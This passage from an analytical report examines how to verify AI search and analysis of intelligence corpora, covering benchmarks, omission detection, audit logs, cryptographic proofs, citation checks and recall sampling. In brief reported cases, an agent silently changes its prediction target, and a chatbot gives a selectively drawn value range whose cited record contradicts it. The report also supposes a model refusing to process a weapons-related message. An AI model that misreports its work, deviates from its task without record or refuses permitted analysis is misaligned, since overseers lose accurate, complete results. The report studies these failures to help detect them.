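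The lengths are realistic for intelligence work. The 500 marked messages in the smuggling case, at 100 words each, come to about 67,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 61 at about that length, although every text in the test was easy to classify on its own. When Bertsch and colleagues gave the four models they tested the correct labels, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. The models therefore had the most trouble picking out the right items and combining them.

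Some low scores came from unanswered questions. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro ran out of space for its reasoning on 45% of questions. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of questions at that length and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. GPT-5 therefore answered more than twice as many questions correctly, but it also gave wrong answers to about 46% of all questions, compared with 15% for GPT-5.2. An analyst may prefer the model that declines more often, because a wrong count, unlike a refusal, isn't visible.

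A second part of the benchmark uses transcripts of a televised role-playing game, with questions such as how many spells the players cast. Fans of the show had compiled the answers by hand. On single episodes of about 55,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.7 and GPT-5 scored 58.7. In a separate test without the transcripts, no run answered more than 6 of 100 questions correctly, so the models had not simply memorised the fans' statistics.

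Bertsch and colleagues also gave GPT-5 a keyword search tool and up to five steps to find the relevant lines. It scored 16 points lower than when it read a whole episode, and 18 points lower with two episodes. Searching first costs less to run, but in this test it hurt the score more than the reduction in distracting text helped.

### Noticing what is absent

Checking a report for omissions is harder still, because the checker has to notice something that is not in the text. Fu and colleagues tested a very simple version of this task. They deleted about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, then gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked them to list the missing lines. The researchers knew the full answer because they had made the deletions.

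The best model at finding deletions, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 69.6%, although the two versions of each text together averaged only about 5,000 tokens. Three of the models were also tested on finding foreign lines inserted into poems and code. Their F1 was nearly 99.5% on poetry and at least 86.2% on code. On average, their F1 was 56.9% lower for deletions than for insertions. Fewer deletions made the task harder, which suggests that models may struggle to notice when a report omits one important fact.

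Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deleted lines because of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each part of a text to the others. Attention works by matching against the words in the input, and a deleted line leaves nothing to match. When the researchers put a marker in place of each deleted line, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because the markers also turn the task into a search for something present. The models date from early 2025. An ordinary file-comparison program would solve this version of the task perfectly, but it could not compare the meaning of a report with that of its sources.

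In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested that harder comparison on notes of medical consultations. They listed the facts in each transcript, had three models audit the lists, and used the lists to correct the clinicians' notes. They then made 500 flawed copies of the corrected notes, removing one fact from 298 and adding or altering one in the other 202. Models read the transcript and scored the notes.

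Across eight ways of setting up the review, the models scored a note with an added or altered fact below its correct version 79 to 94% of the time. They did so for notes with a missing fact 50 to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several answers did not make detection good enough to use. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so the weakness may be specific to models.

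The models did better when they first listed every fact in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. With a separate check for each fact, they flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. When they did everything in a single call, they flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions, still missing almost two thirds, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

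An agency should therefore put little trust in a model's assurance that nothing is missing from the smuggling report. It would do better to list the main points of the 460 marked but uncited messages and check each point against the report. This check cannot find messages that the system never marked.

### Dividing the reading among many calls

Systems can avoid some of these problems by giving a model less to read at a time. *Oolong*'s main test consists of independent items, and Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that a system could label each one in a separate model call and count the labels with ordinary code. The only errors left would then be in the labels.

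*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a more flexible method. The long text is stored in a programming environment and never enters the main model's input as a whole. The main model writes code to inspect the text, splits it into pieces, calls itself or another model on each piece, and combines the results. On *Oolong*, a version built on Qwen3-Coder judged the meaning of each line in a separate call. Without those calls, the same model had to use keyword rules. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the smaller GPT-5-mini used this way outperformed GPT-5 on difficult long-text tests and cost less per question.

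The method is not reliable with every model. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the results with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The recursion could lead these models to make redundant calls, which sharply increased time and cost and produced answers in unusable formats.

Splitting the data between calls also makes it harder to connect items. If the message about the fruit and the one that explains the code go to different calls, each call may report nothing of interest. The main model can solve this by passing newly discovered code words to later calls and sending earlier pieces out again, but only if one of the calls reported the explanation.

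### How far the results apply to intelligence holdings

Neither 21 nor 25% is a reliable estimate of what an agency's system would find. *TaxoBench* measures agreement with one team's choice of papers, and another team might have chosen differently. An agent gets no credit for finding an equally good paper that the team left out. Zhang and colleagues had people organise papers but did not have them repeat the search, so there is no human recall figure to compare with the agents'.

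Expert work can be a poor answer key even when the sources are fixed. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes and found that every one differed materially from its transcript. The notes averaged about 11 such discrepancies each in one collection and 7 in the other. Some of these were facts that a clinician might reasonably leave out, but a system scored against such notes would still lose marks for reporting them correctly.

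Agencies also have an advantage over web agents, which can read only what a search engine returns and a website lets them open. An agency holds its corpus and can have a model assess every message in it. When HaystackID had a system assess legal documents this way, recall was about 91% on the files it kept in the test. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but reading everything avoids missing documents during search, which probably accounts for much of the low recall in *TaxoBench*.

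In other respects, public material is easier to search than smugglers' messages. Researchers give their papers descriptive titles and abstracts, cite one another and want readers to find their work. Models may also have learned about well-known papers in training. Many of the *DeepSearchQA* questions draw on official tables with a row for every country or airport. Smugglers' messages may be in code, in several languages or poorly transcribed, and no published table lists them.

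Relevant items are also far rarer in an intelligence corpus. About 40% of HaystackID's documents were relevant, compared with 0.008% of the messages in the smuggling case (800 of 10 million). Suppose a model judges every message, finds 91% of the relevant ones and wrongly marks one in a thousand of the others. It would mark 728 relevant messages and about 10,000 irrelevant ones, a precision of 7%. At 100 words each, the marked messages would total about 1.4 million tokens, more than ten times the length at which GPT-5 scored 46 on *Oolong*. A stricter threshold or a second round of checks would reduce the number of marked messages, but would probably also discard some of the 728 relevant ones.

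## What logs, citations and cryptographic proofs can confirm

An agency that does not know the full answer can still record what its system did. Processing logs show which messages went through each step, and cryptographic proofs make such records very hard to falsify. Citations link statements in a report to particular messages. These records can establish some facts about an analysis beyond reasonable doubt, but they do not measure recall.

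### Reconciling the logs

To reconcile its logs, an agency gives every message a permanent identifier at collection. It then checks that each identifier either reached the next step or appears on a list of dropped messages with the reason stated. In the smuggling case, the result might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Step | Messages in | Messages out | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
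| Ingestion | 10,000,000 | 9,100,000 | 840,000 duplicates, 60,000 unreadable files |
| Retrieval | 9,100,000 | 5,000 | 9,095,000 ranked too low |
| Model calls | 5,000 | 4,800 | 135 cut short, 40 errors, 25 refusals |
| Marking | 4,800 | 500 | 4,300 judged not relevant |
| Drafting | 500 | 40 | 460 marked but not cited |

If the software treats a missing verdict as "not relevant", the 200 messages lost in the model calls join the set-aside items with no sign that the model never judged them. Model calls may also fail more often on relevant messages than on others. For example, a model trained not to help with weapons might refuse to judge a message about missile guidance.

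Ordinary error logs can miss some of these failures. A refusal usually arrives as normal text, so the agency has to search the replies for ones without a valid verdict. To find messages that the software cut short, it has to compare each stored message's length with the length the model received. Once it has the list, one person could read all 200 messages in a day.

The agency must compare message identifiers, not just totals. If ingestion dropped 300 messages and loaded 300 others twice, the totals would still match.

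*Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI* (Hashimoto and Tomai, 2026) gives a practical example of such a comparison. Nine AI agents ran 100 analyses of a database with more than 4 million measurements, mostly of materials that convert heat into electricity, and saved 4,632 files. When the researchers later combined the findings, they could load only 98 of the 100 sets. One analysis had no file with the expected name and layout, and another had its entries in a different structure.

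The researchers also tried to recompute the prediction accuracy that each analysis had reported. They could reproduce 13 of the 100 figures, and 81 analyses had left no usable file of predictions. An earlier trial had produced 418 analysis folders, but even an accurate count of folders would have been a very misleading measure of progress. Only 206 of them contained any entries for the shared knowledge base, and one analysis had supplied about three quarters of all the entries.

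Logs often omit the reasons for a decision. Partway through the 100 analyses, one agent changed the quantity the others were supposed to predict. Hashimoto and Tomai found the document where the change first appears, but no record of why the agent made it.

Some systems record an assessment that they have found enough information. *DataMosaic* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that keeps a step-by-step trace of its work, and lists completeness among the system's requirements. One component assesses whether the retrieved information is sufficient and can trigger another search. A trace from this system would prove that the component had assessed the information as sufficient, but not that the assessment was correct.

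A log that matches the agency's list of messages confirms that the software accounted for every message on that list. It cannot reveal messages missing from the list, and a garbled transcript counts the same as any other message. The check also depends on trusting whoever keeps the log, since an operator who can edit it can make it match the list.

### Committing to a corpus

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets an outsider detect later changes to a corpus without storing a copy of it. The tree relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short number, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one letter of the file changes the number completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

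The agency hashes each of its 10 million messages, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. This leaves 5 million hashes, which it pairs and hashes again. After 24 rounds, one hash remains, called the root. The agency gives the root and the number of messages to an outside auditor, such as an inspector general, before the analysis begins.

If the auditor later wants to check whether a particular message was in the corpus, the agency produces the message and the 24 hashes (768 bytes in all) that it was paired with on the way up to the root. The auditor repeats the 24 steps and compares the result with the root. The two would not match if the agency had altered the message. Someone with the hashes could test guesses at short messages against them, so the agency should add a random value to each message before hashing it.

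Once the auditor has the root of the corpus's Merkle tree, they can check whether the corpus has changed since. They cannot use the root to detect that a damaged file never entered the corpus. Commitments are therefore more useful when the collection systems make them as messages arrive, because the auditor can then compare the collection systems' trees with the one for the analysis.

### Proving that a query omitted nothing

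An agency can also use a sorted hash tree to prove that a database query returned every matching record. Suppose the agency has built a tree of messages sorted by sender and then time, and an analyst asks for all messages sent from one telephone in March. The query returns 214 messages, plus the messages immediately before and after them in the tree.

The auditor uses the hashes to confirm that all 216 messages belong to the tree and occupy consecutive positions. The message before the 214 dates from February, and the one after them from April. Because the tree is in order, any other March message from that telephone would have to lie between these two, but the 214 already fill every position there.

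The same method can prove that messages are absent. If the telephone sent nothing in March, the agency shows two neighbouring messages, one from before March and one from after. A report can then state that the corpus contains no March message recorded under that number, with a certainty that very few negative findings can have.

The proof assumes that the tree is in order, so someone must check the whole tree once, or the agency must prove its order. The search condition must also be one that software can apply exactly. An agency could prove that it had returned every message containing the word "gyroscope", if its keyword index was correct. But it could not prove in this way that it had returned every message about gyroscopes, because a coded message such as "the fruit comes Thursday" could refer to them without using the word.

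Semantic search makes the proof much harder. To show that the 5,000 retrieved messages were the closest to the query, the agency would have to prove that every other message scored lower. That requires proving the calculation behind each score.

### Proving that a model ran on every message

A proof of computation lets a checker confirm, without repeating the calculation, that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. In a zero-knowledge version, the checker also learns nothing about the secret inputs, which would suit an oversight body without clearance to read the messages.

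*NanoZK* (2026) describes a method that works through a language model layer by layer. The agency would use it as follows.

1. It commits to the model's weights, the numbers that the model acquired in training.
2. It runs the model on a message, and hashes the values that each layer passes to the next and the final output.
3. For each layer, it generates a proof that the layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights.
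4. The auditor checks that the weights belong to the announced model, that the layers join up, and that every proof is valid.

To cover a whole corpus, the agency would also have to prove that each input consisted of the agreed instructions and a message from the hash tree. It would need a valid proof for each of the 10 million positions in the tree.

Cryptographic proofs require a very large amount of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares full proofs, made with an earlier system called zkLLM, with a lighter method for Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion weights. The table multiplies the figures for one run by 10 million, assuming a single machine.

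| | Full proof, one run | Full proofs, 10 million runs | Lighter method, one run | Lighter method, 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to prove or commit | 388.3 seconds | 123 years | 5.8 milliseconds | 16 hours |
| Size of proof | 183 kilobytes | 1.8 terabytes | 3.4 megabytes | 34 terabytes |
| Time to verify | 2.36 seconds | 273 days | 12.44 milliseconds | 35 hours |

About 6,400 machines could produce the full proofs in a week. The lighter method needs far less computing because it commits to the whole calculation but reveals only the values along a path through the network. It therefore only spot-checks each run and could miss an error elsewhere in the network.

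Today's leading models are far larger than Llama-2-7B. As a rough extrapolation, if proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 700 billion weights would need almost 11 hours per message. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on the related problem of proving how a developer trained a model, tests sizes up to 13 billion weights, but its proving times are sums of separately timed operations, not timings of a complete proof.

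Random challenges would make the proving time manageable. The agency would commit to all 10 million results, and the auditor would then demand full proofs for 300 messages chosen at random. For Llama-2-7B, those proofs would take about 32 hours on one machine. If the system had skipped 1% of the corpus, the auditor would have a 95% chance of choosing at least one skipped message. But if it had skipped only ten messages, the chance would be 0.03%.

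An auditor who is allowed to see both the model and the messages can simply rerun the model on a random sample of the messages and compare the verdicts. This needs no cryptography, although the verdicts may differ slightly between runs. Proofs of computation are worth using mainly when the auditor is not allowed to see the data, or when two agencies do not trust each other's logs.

Even a perfect set of proofs would establish only that each message went into the model and that the model did its arithmetic correctly. If the model misclassifies the message about fruit as small talk and marks it irrelevant, the proof is still valid, because the weights do produce that output. If the instructions are to find only messages that mention missile parts, the proof will confirm that the model followed inadequate instructions.

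A proof also would not show that the model made useful use of a message. A language model performs the calculation called attention on every message, whether or not the result affects the answer. The models that Lu and colleagues tested got some questions wrong even when their input contained the necessary evidence, and a proof of each run would have confirmed only that the model had received that evidence.

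### Checking citations claim by claim

Citations allow a more direct test of what the model wrote. A checker divides the report into single claims, opens the source for each, and decides whether it supports the claim. For example, "The network will move gyroscopes through the port on Thursday" contains separate claims about who is acting, what they are moving, where and when. The cited message may support the day but not mention gyroscopes. The checker should also check the original recording or text, because a translation can contain the same mistake as the report.

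Hashimoto and Tomai published a small audit of this kind. They randomly drew 30 of the 1,474 statements that their agents had recorded as relations or findings, three for each of ten research themes. An AI model, Claude, compared each statement with the saved records of the analyses.

| Result | Statements |
|---|---|
| Consistent with the records | 12 |
| Partly consistent | 15 |
| Inconsistent | 2 |
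| No numbers to check | 1 |

Most of the partly consistent statements gave correct numbers but added a generalisation that the records did not support, such as "stable across all cycles". Checking such a generalisation requires the records of every cycle, not just the single record needed to check a number. A claim that nobody in the smuggling network mentioned a second port is hard to check for the same reason.

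The audit is too small to give a precise error rate. It found 12 of 30 statements consistent, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. The researchers read the list of statements and verdicts but did not themselves compare the statements with the source records. Two AI models later graded the statements again without seeing the first verdicts, and the researchers had not yet settled 18 of the 30 when they submitted the paper.

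A statement can also match its record when the record is wrong. Hashimoto and Tomai built a question-answering system on the agents' records, and one of its answers gave a measured value of 2.9664 for zT, the standard measure of how well a material converts heat into electricity. The record contained that number, but it came from a 1983 paper that had reported a different quantity, Z, and the software had stored the figure without multiplying it by the temperature. They estimate that the true value was about 0.84.

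Another wrong value from the 1983 paper appeared in 56 files from 13 analyses, so a checker looking for corroboration would have found many files that agreed. The AI agents that traced a later answer to its sources missed the same kind of mistake. A model from a second company detected it, and the researchers then found it in 6 of the 12 analyses that could have been affected.

An accurate citation may not show where a statement came from. A model can write a sentence from memory, or from an uncited message, and then attach a source that happens to support it. A checker who compares the sentence with the cited source will find nothing wrong. If the agency later learns that the uncited message was fabricated, a search of the citations will not show that the report relied on it.

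An answer from the Japanese team's earlier trial shows that a citation may not identify where a statement came from. Asked about bismuth telluride, a chatbot reported experimental zT values of 0.19 to 0.45 at around 250 to 350 kelvin. Its saved steps show that it had collected 32 values and printed the ten with the lowest temperatures, and that both ends of the zT range came from those ten. One of the records it cited gives a value of 0.018 at 333 kelvin, which contradicts the range and was not among the ten.

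An ordinary citation check would catch this example because the record doesn't match the statement. If the record had contained a value of 0.3, the check would have passed, and only the saved steps would have shown that the range came from somewhere else. The chatbot's range also left out three of the printed values in that temperature band (0.109, 0.116 and 1.14), although it reported 1.14 separately. Checking whether 0.19 and 0.45 were real measurements would not have revealed these omissions.

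### Removing an item and running the system again

Removal tests check whether a report used a message, in the practical sense that the report depended on it. The agency runs the system several times with the message and several times without it, then compares the findings, the stated confidence and the caveats. For example, if a shipment date appears in the runs with the message but not in the runs without it, the report depended on the message, even if it doesn't cite it.

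The cost depends on how much of the analysis the agency has to repeat. The table assumes five runs for each message removed, 100 words per message, and an invented price of $1 per million tokens.

| Messages removed one at a time | What the system repeats | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million | Reading the whole corpus | 67 quadrillion | $67 billion |
| The 5,000 that retrieval passed on | Reading those 5,000 | 17 billion | $17,000 |
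| The 500 marked as relevant | Drafting the report | 168 million | $168 |

In a simple system, where the model judges each message separately, the agency needs to test only the messages that the model marked, because removing an unmarked message does not change the material from which the model drafts the report. With an agent, a message that it reads and rejects may still influence its next query. The agency would therefore have to test at least the 5,000 messages that the agent read, and repeat the agent's searches.

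The test is affordable only because it skips nearly everything the system set aside. Spending $67 billion would not solve the problem of omissions, because the test cannot distinguish a crucial message that the system overlooked from an irrelevant one. Removing either leaves the report unchanged.

### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN described a case in which checking the source mattered a great deal (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). A report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

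CNN based its account on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and the military has not confirmed it. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that the Pentagon and the regional command involved did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

The sources said that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The intelligence had come from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. According to the Hindustan Times's retelling, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts held by the government and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial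 or government product.

The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives a different version of one step, in which the analyst supplied the mixture of secret and public material. If so, a checker would need to examine how the chatbot misread the material it received. If the chatbot searched the holdings itself, the checker would also need to examine which evidence it left out.

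Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence. They called off the operation after finding that an analyst had prepared the report with an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false", and another said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

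The check succeeded because the report contained a specific claim about one ship's cargo, the intelligence behind the claim still existed, and the planned boarding gave officials a strong reason to examine it. A routine comparison of the report with the manifest might have exposed the mistake before any aircraft took off. The report's standard format probably made the mistake harder to notice, since military readers are used to trusting reports in that format.

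The officials' check did not establish whether the chatbot had missed anything. CNN could not determine what the real cargo was. Government files might have contained an intercept that described it, but disproving the report's main claim would not have revealed that intercept.

A US strike in the same war, which hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, may be an example of an omission. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note saying that one of its targets was a school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. Whoever was at fault, checking the sources cited for a target would not reveal a note that nobody had cited.

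Suppose a second ship really had been carrying the components that spring, and the chatbot had mistaken its manifest for a list of ordinary machine parts. No report would have gone out, so officials would have had no claim to examine. To find that ship, someone would have had to read the manifests the system had set aside.

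## Estimating missed items by random sampling

People can estimate how many relevant messages the system missed in the smuggling case by reading a random sample of the 9,999,500 messages it set aside. Lawyers developed this check for civil lawsuits, in which each side must search its own files for documents that the other side has requested. A company may hold millions of documents, and its opponent cannot look through them to see what the search missed.

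Confidence in a search is a poor guide to its recall, the share of relevant documents it finds. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law-review guide to checking such searches by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, describes a 1985 experiment in which experienced legal staff ran keyword searches on a real set of documents. They believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant ones but were finding about 20%. Three of the guide's five authors work for Relativity, which sells AI review software and so has a commercial interest in the guide's conclusion that existing checks are adequate for generative AI, but anyone can verify the guide's arithmetic.

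Since 2012, US courts have accepted technology-assisted review, in which software helps select documents. In its older form, lawyers label examples and a program learns from them to rank the rest. With generative AI, lawyers write instructions and a language model judges each document. The same sampling methods work for both because they test only the result of the search.

### What a clean sample rules out

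The agency has a computer pick a random sample from the full list of set-aside messages. Reviewers then judge each sampled message by the written rules for relevance. The share of the sample they find relevant is an estimate of elusion, the share of all set-aside messages that are relevant.

Suppose the reviewers read n messages and find nothing relevant. If elusion is e, each randomly chosen message has a probability of 1 − e of being irrelevant, so the chance that all n are irrelevant is (1 − e)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of e at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

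(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small values of e, ln(1 − e) is almost exactly −e, which gives

e ≈ 3/n.

Elusion is the share of the messages rejected by the AI that are actually relevant. If reviewers check a random sample of n rejected messages and find none that are relevant, they can be about 95% confident that elusion is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Finding no relevant messages in a sample of 300 puts elusion below about 1%, and finding none in 3,000 puts it below about 0.1%.

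An elusion of 0.1% can still mean that the system missed most of the relevant messages, because 0.1% of 10 million messages is 10,000. Even if all 500 marked messages were relevant, the system might have found only 500 of 10,500, a recall of about 5%. If it had instead found 40,000 relevant messages, the same clean sample would imply a recall of at least 80%, because at most about 10,000 of 50,000 would be missing. A clean sample gives an upper estimate of the number of missed messages, and the agency has to compare that estimate with the number found.

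We can learn little from a clean sample of 3,000 when relevant messages are rare. In the invented example from the start of this report, the system found 400 relevant messages, and the total was either 800 or 4,000. If it missed 400, 89% of such samples would be clean. If it missed 3,600, 34% would still be clean, so a clean sample is weak evidence that recall is 50% rather than 10%.

To support a claim of 80% recall with 400 messages found, the agency would have to rule out having missed more than 100. That takes a random sample of 300,000 messages that contains no missed ones. Reading 3,000 messages would take about two months at the final pace of the two San Diego reviewers who handled the messages before the Fort Hood shooting, and reading 300,000 would take more than 16 years.

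If the sample of 3,000 contains one relevant message, the best estimate is that the system missed about 3,300 relevant messages. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80 to 18,600, so recall could be between 2% and 83%. The message itself may be more useful than the estimate, since the agency can find out why the system missed it and search for others like it.

### Why low elusion can hide low recall

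People often mistake an elusion of 3% for a recall of 97%. Ahmadia and colleagues warn against this with a hypothetical collection of a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The software marks 100,000 documents as relevant, but only 55,000 of them are. The other 45,000 relevant documents are among the 900,000 set aside, so elusion is 5% (45,000 of 900,000) and recall is 55% (55,000 of 100,000).

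A second example in the guide shows how uncertain the result can be. An early sample suggests that about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant. The software marks 8,500 as relevant. Reviewers then sample 1,500 of the remaining 491,500 and find 10 relevant ones, which implies about 3,290 missed documents and a recall of 67%. The guide gives a confidence interval of 41 to 83%. This interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the total of 10,000 as exact when it is an estimate from a sample.

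An agency can sometimes learn more from the same amount of reading by dividing the set-aside messages into groups, a method called stratified sampling. In the invented log of the smuggling case, the model read and rejected 4,300 messages, while retrieval ranked 9,095,000 too low for the model to see. The San Diego reviewers could read all 4,300 in about three months and count the model's mistakes. The agency would have to sample the much larger group, and even if it read 3,000 of those messages and found no missed ones, the group could still contain up to about 9,100.

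The computer must draw the sample from a list of everything the agency wants the estimate to cover. If the list omits the 60,000 unreadable files, for example, the estimate does not apply to them.

### Estimating recall directly

A second method is to sample the whole corpus, including the messages the system marked. Reviewers judge whether each sampled message is relevant without seeing whether the system marked it. The agency then estimates recall as the share of relevant messages in the sample that the system had marked.

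The number of relevant messages needed depends on the margin of error m and the true recall p. At 95% confidence, it is

r = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

Recall is unknown beforehand, so planners usually assume the worst case, p = 0.5. For a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives r ≈ 385. If recall is near 90%, r ≈ 140 is enough.

The figure of 385 counts only the relevant documents in the sample, though lawyers often quote it as the size of the whole sample. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, point out that if 1% of a collection is relevant, reviewers must read about 38,500 documents to find 385 relevant ones. They call such samples "prohibitively expensive in many settings". The table extends the calculation to rarer material, with reading times at the San Diego pace.

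| Relevant share of the corpus | Messages to sample | Reading time for two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,850 | 2.5 months |
| 1% | 38,500 | 2 years |
| 0.04% (4,000 in 10 million) | 962,500 | 53 years |
| 0.008% (800 in 10 million) | 4.8 million | 263 years |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 38.5 million | 2,100 years |

The last sample is almost four times the size of the corpus. If only one message in 100,000 were relevant, the corpus would contain 100 relevant messages, so the agency could not find 385 even by reading every message.

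The formula gives too large a sample size when the sample is a large part of the corpus. With 800 relevant messages, a corrected calculation gives about 3.2 million messages instead of 4.8 million. The agency could reduce this to about 2 million by reading all 500 marked messages and sampling only the set-aside ones. That is still far more than any team could read for one question, so for very rare material an agency has to accept a much wider margin or use another kind of test.

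### Rules for deciding when to stop

In many legal reviews, software ranks the documents, people read down from the top, and the review team has to decide when to stop. Teams commonly draw a random sample beforehand, check after each batch how many of the sample's relevant documents the review has reached, and stop as soon as the estimated recall meets the target.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, prove that this practice falls short of its target on average. In their simplest example, every document in a large collection is relevant and the target is 50%. If the sample contains 10 documents, the review stops when it reaches the fifth. The expected recall at that point is

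0.5 × 10/11 ≈ 45%.

The review tends to stop when chance has put the sampled documents near the top of the ranking. This bias shrinks quickly as the sample grows, and with a sample of 100, expected recall rises to 49.5%. But even when the estimate is right on average, about half of all reviews fall below the target, as Yang and colleagues note, so guaranteeing the target requires a safety margin.

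The rule that Lewis, Yang and Frieder propose builds in this margin. Before the review begins, its managers fix the target recall t, the confidence level, and the number r of relevant documents in the random sample. The rule then gives the number j of those documents that the review must reach before it may stop. For 95% confidence, j is the smallest number for which

Σ C(r, k) tᵏ (1 − t)ʳ⁻ᵏ ≥ 0.95, summed from k = 0 to j − 1,

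where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from r. The sum is the probability that a review with recall t would have reached fewer than j of the sampled documents. If recall were still below t, the review would therefore have at most a 5% chance of having reached j of them.

For a recall target of 80%, the smallest usable sample has 14 relevant documents, and the review must have found all of them. A review with 80% recall would do so only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). Thirteen would be too few because the chance would be 5.5% (0.8¹³), which is above the 5% limit.

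Constant checking does not weaken this guarantee, because the review can stop only at a count chosen in advance. Its managers therefore cannot stop it when the estimate happens to look good.

An agency could use the same numbers in a single test of a finished AI search. The table's first two columns come from Lewis and colleagues. The third gives the calculated chance that a search of a large collection would pass if its true recall were 90%. The fourth gives the number of messages reviewers would have to read to assemble the sample in the smuggling case if 800 messages were relevant.

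| Relevant messages in the sample | Number the search must have found | Chance of passing with 90% recall | Messages to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 23% | 175,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 62% | 625,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 97% | 2 million |
| 457 | 380 | over 99% | 5.7 million |

A small sample takes little work to collect, but a test based on it rejects many good searches. In a ranked review, it also makes people read much further than necessary, because they have to continue until they reach every sampled document. Lewis and colleagues find that a larger sample reduces the total work in almost all the situations they examined. A small sample is also sensitive to mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly labels one of the 14 documents as relevant, people might have to read almost the whole collection before they reach it.

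David Lewis worked for a company that sells review software when he and his colleagues published the rule. The rule's guarantee follows from probability theory and does not depend on the company's data.

### Sampling until the result is clean

Many teams use a simpler procedure. They search until they seem to have found nearly everything, then draw a random sample of the unread documents. If the sample contains nothing relevant, they stop. Otherwise they use the sample to improve the search and later draw another.

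Lewis and colleagues reject this procedure because it gives the search repeated chances to pass by luck. Suppose that just over 10,000 relevant messages remain among the 10 million. A sample of 3,000 then has about a 5% chance of being clean. If the agency draws ten samples and the search hardly improves between them, the chance that at least one is clean is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With 20 samples, the chance is 64%. The agency would then report with "95% confidence" that fewer than 10,000 relevant messages remain, although its procedure had a 40% or 64% chance of producing that false statement.

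An agency can avoid this by setting a maximum number of attempts beforehand and dividing the 5% risk among them. With five attempts, each gets 1%. Since ln 0.01 is about −4.6, the bound for a clean sample becomes 4.6/n, and reviewers need 4,600 clean messages instead of 3,000 to show that elusion is below 0.1%. The report should also state how many earlier samples failed.

The problem also arises when lawyers rewrite an AI model's instructions. In *Anatomy of a Gen AI Review*, a case study on Relativity's website, Sexton warns that anyone who changes the instructions after seeing the validation results must validate again with a new sample. A new sample prevents the lawyers from fitting the instructions to documents they have already seen, but it also gives them another chance to pass by luck.

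### What courts and lawyers accept for generative AI

US courts have not set a standard recall for AI review. Many lawyers consider a review complete at 75 or 80% recall, which Ahmadia and colleagues call a misconception. The federal rules require a search that is reasonable and proportionate to the case. In a 2024 order that the guide cites, a court required the parties in a lawsuit against Uber to disclose recall and prevalence but declined to set a figure for either.

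Sexton, who works for a company that runs such reviews, describes a typical one, with some facts changed for confidentiality. The client collected 821,523 documents for a contract dispute. Keyword searches and other restrictions reduced these to 197,010, plus 4,932 files that the AI tool could not process. People had to examine those files separately. The team revised its instructions to the model 13 times, testing them on 206 documents.

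Two lawyers then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents, and the team compared their decisions with the model's. About 14% were relevant, so the estimate of recall depended on roughly 140 documents. The client gave its opponents the confidence intervals for recall and precision before the full run, and neither side set a minimum. Validation took 14 of the 19.5 hours lawyers spent on the project.

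A thousand documents were enough because relevant material was common. A random sample of a thousand messages from the smuggling case would have less than a one in ten chance of containing even one relevant message. Sexton's figures, like HaystackID's, do not cover the documents removed beforehand, in this case roughly 620,000.

Three orders from one federal district court in California, issued within about a week in 2026, differ on how much a party must disclose. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn used Relativity's AI tool to make the final relevance decision on each document, and people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs did not object to the AI decisions, but they asked for elusion estimates, error rates and the number of human reviewers.

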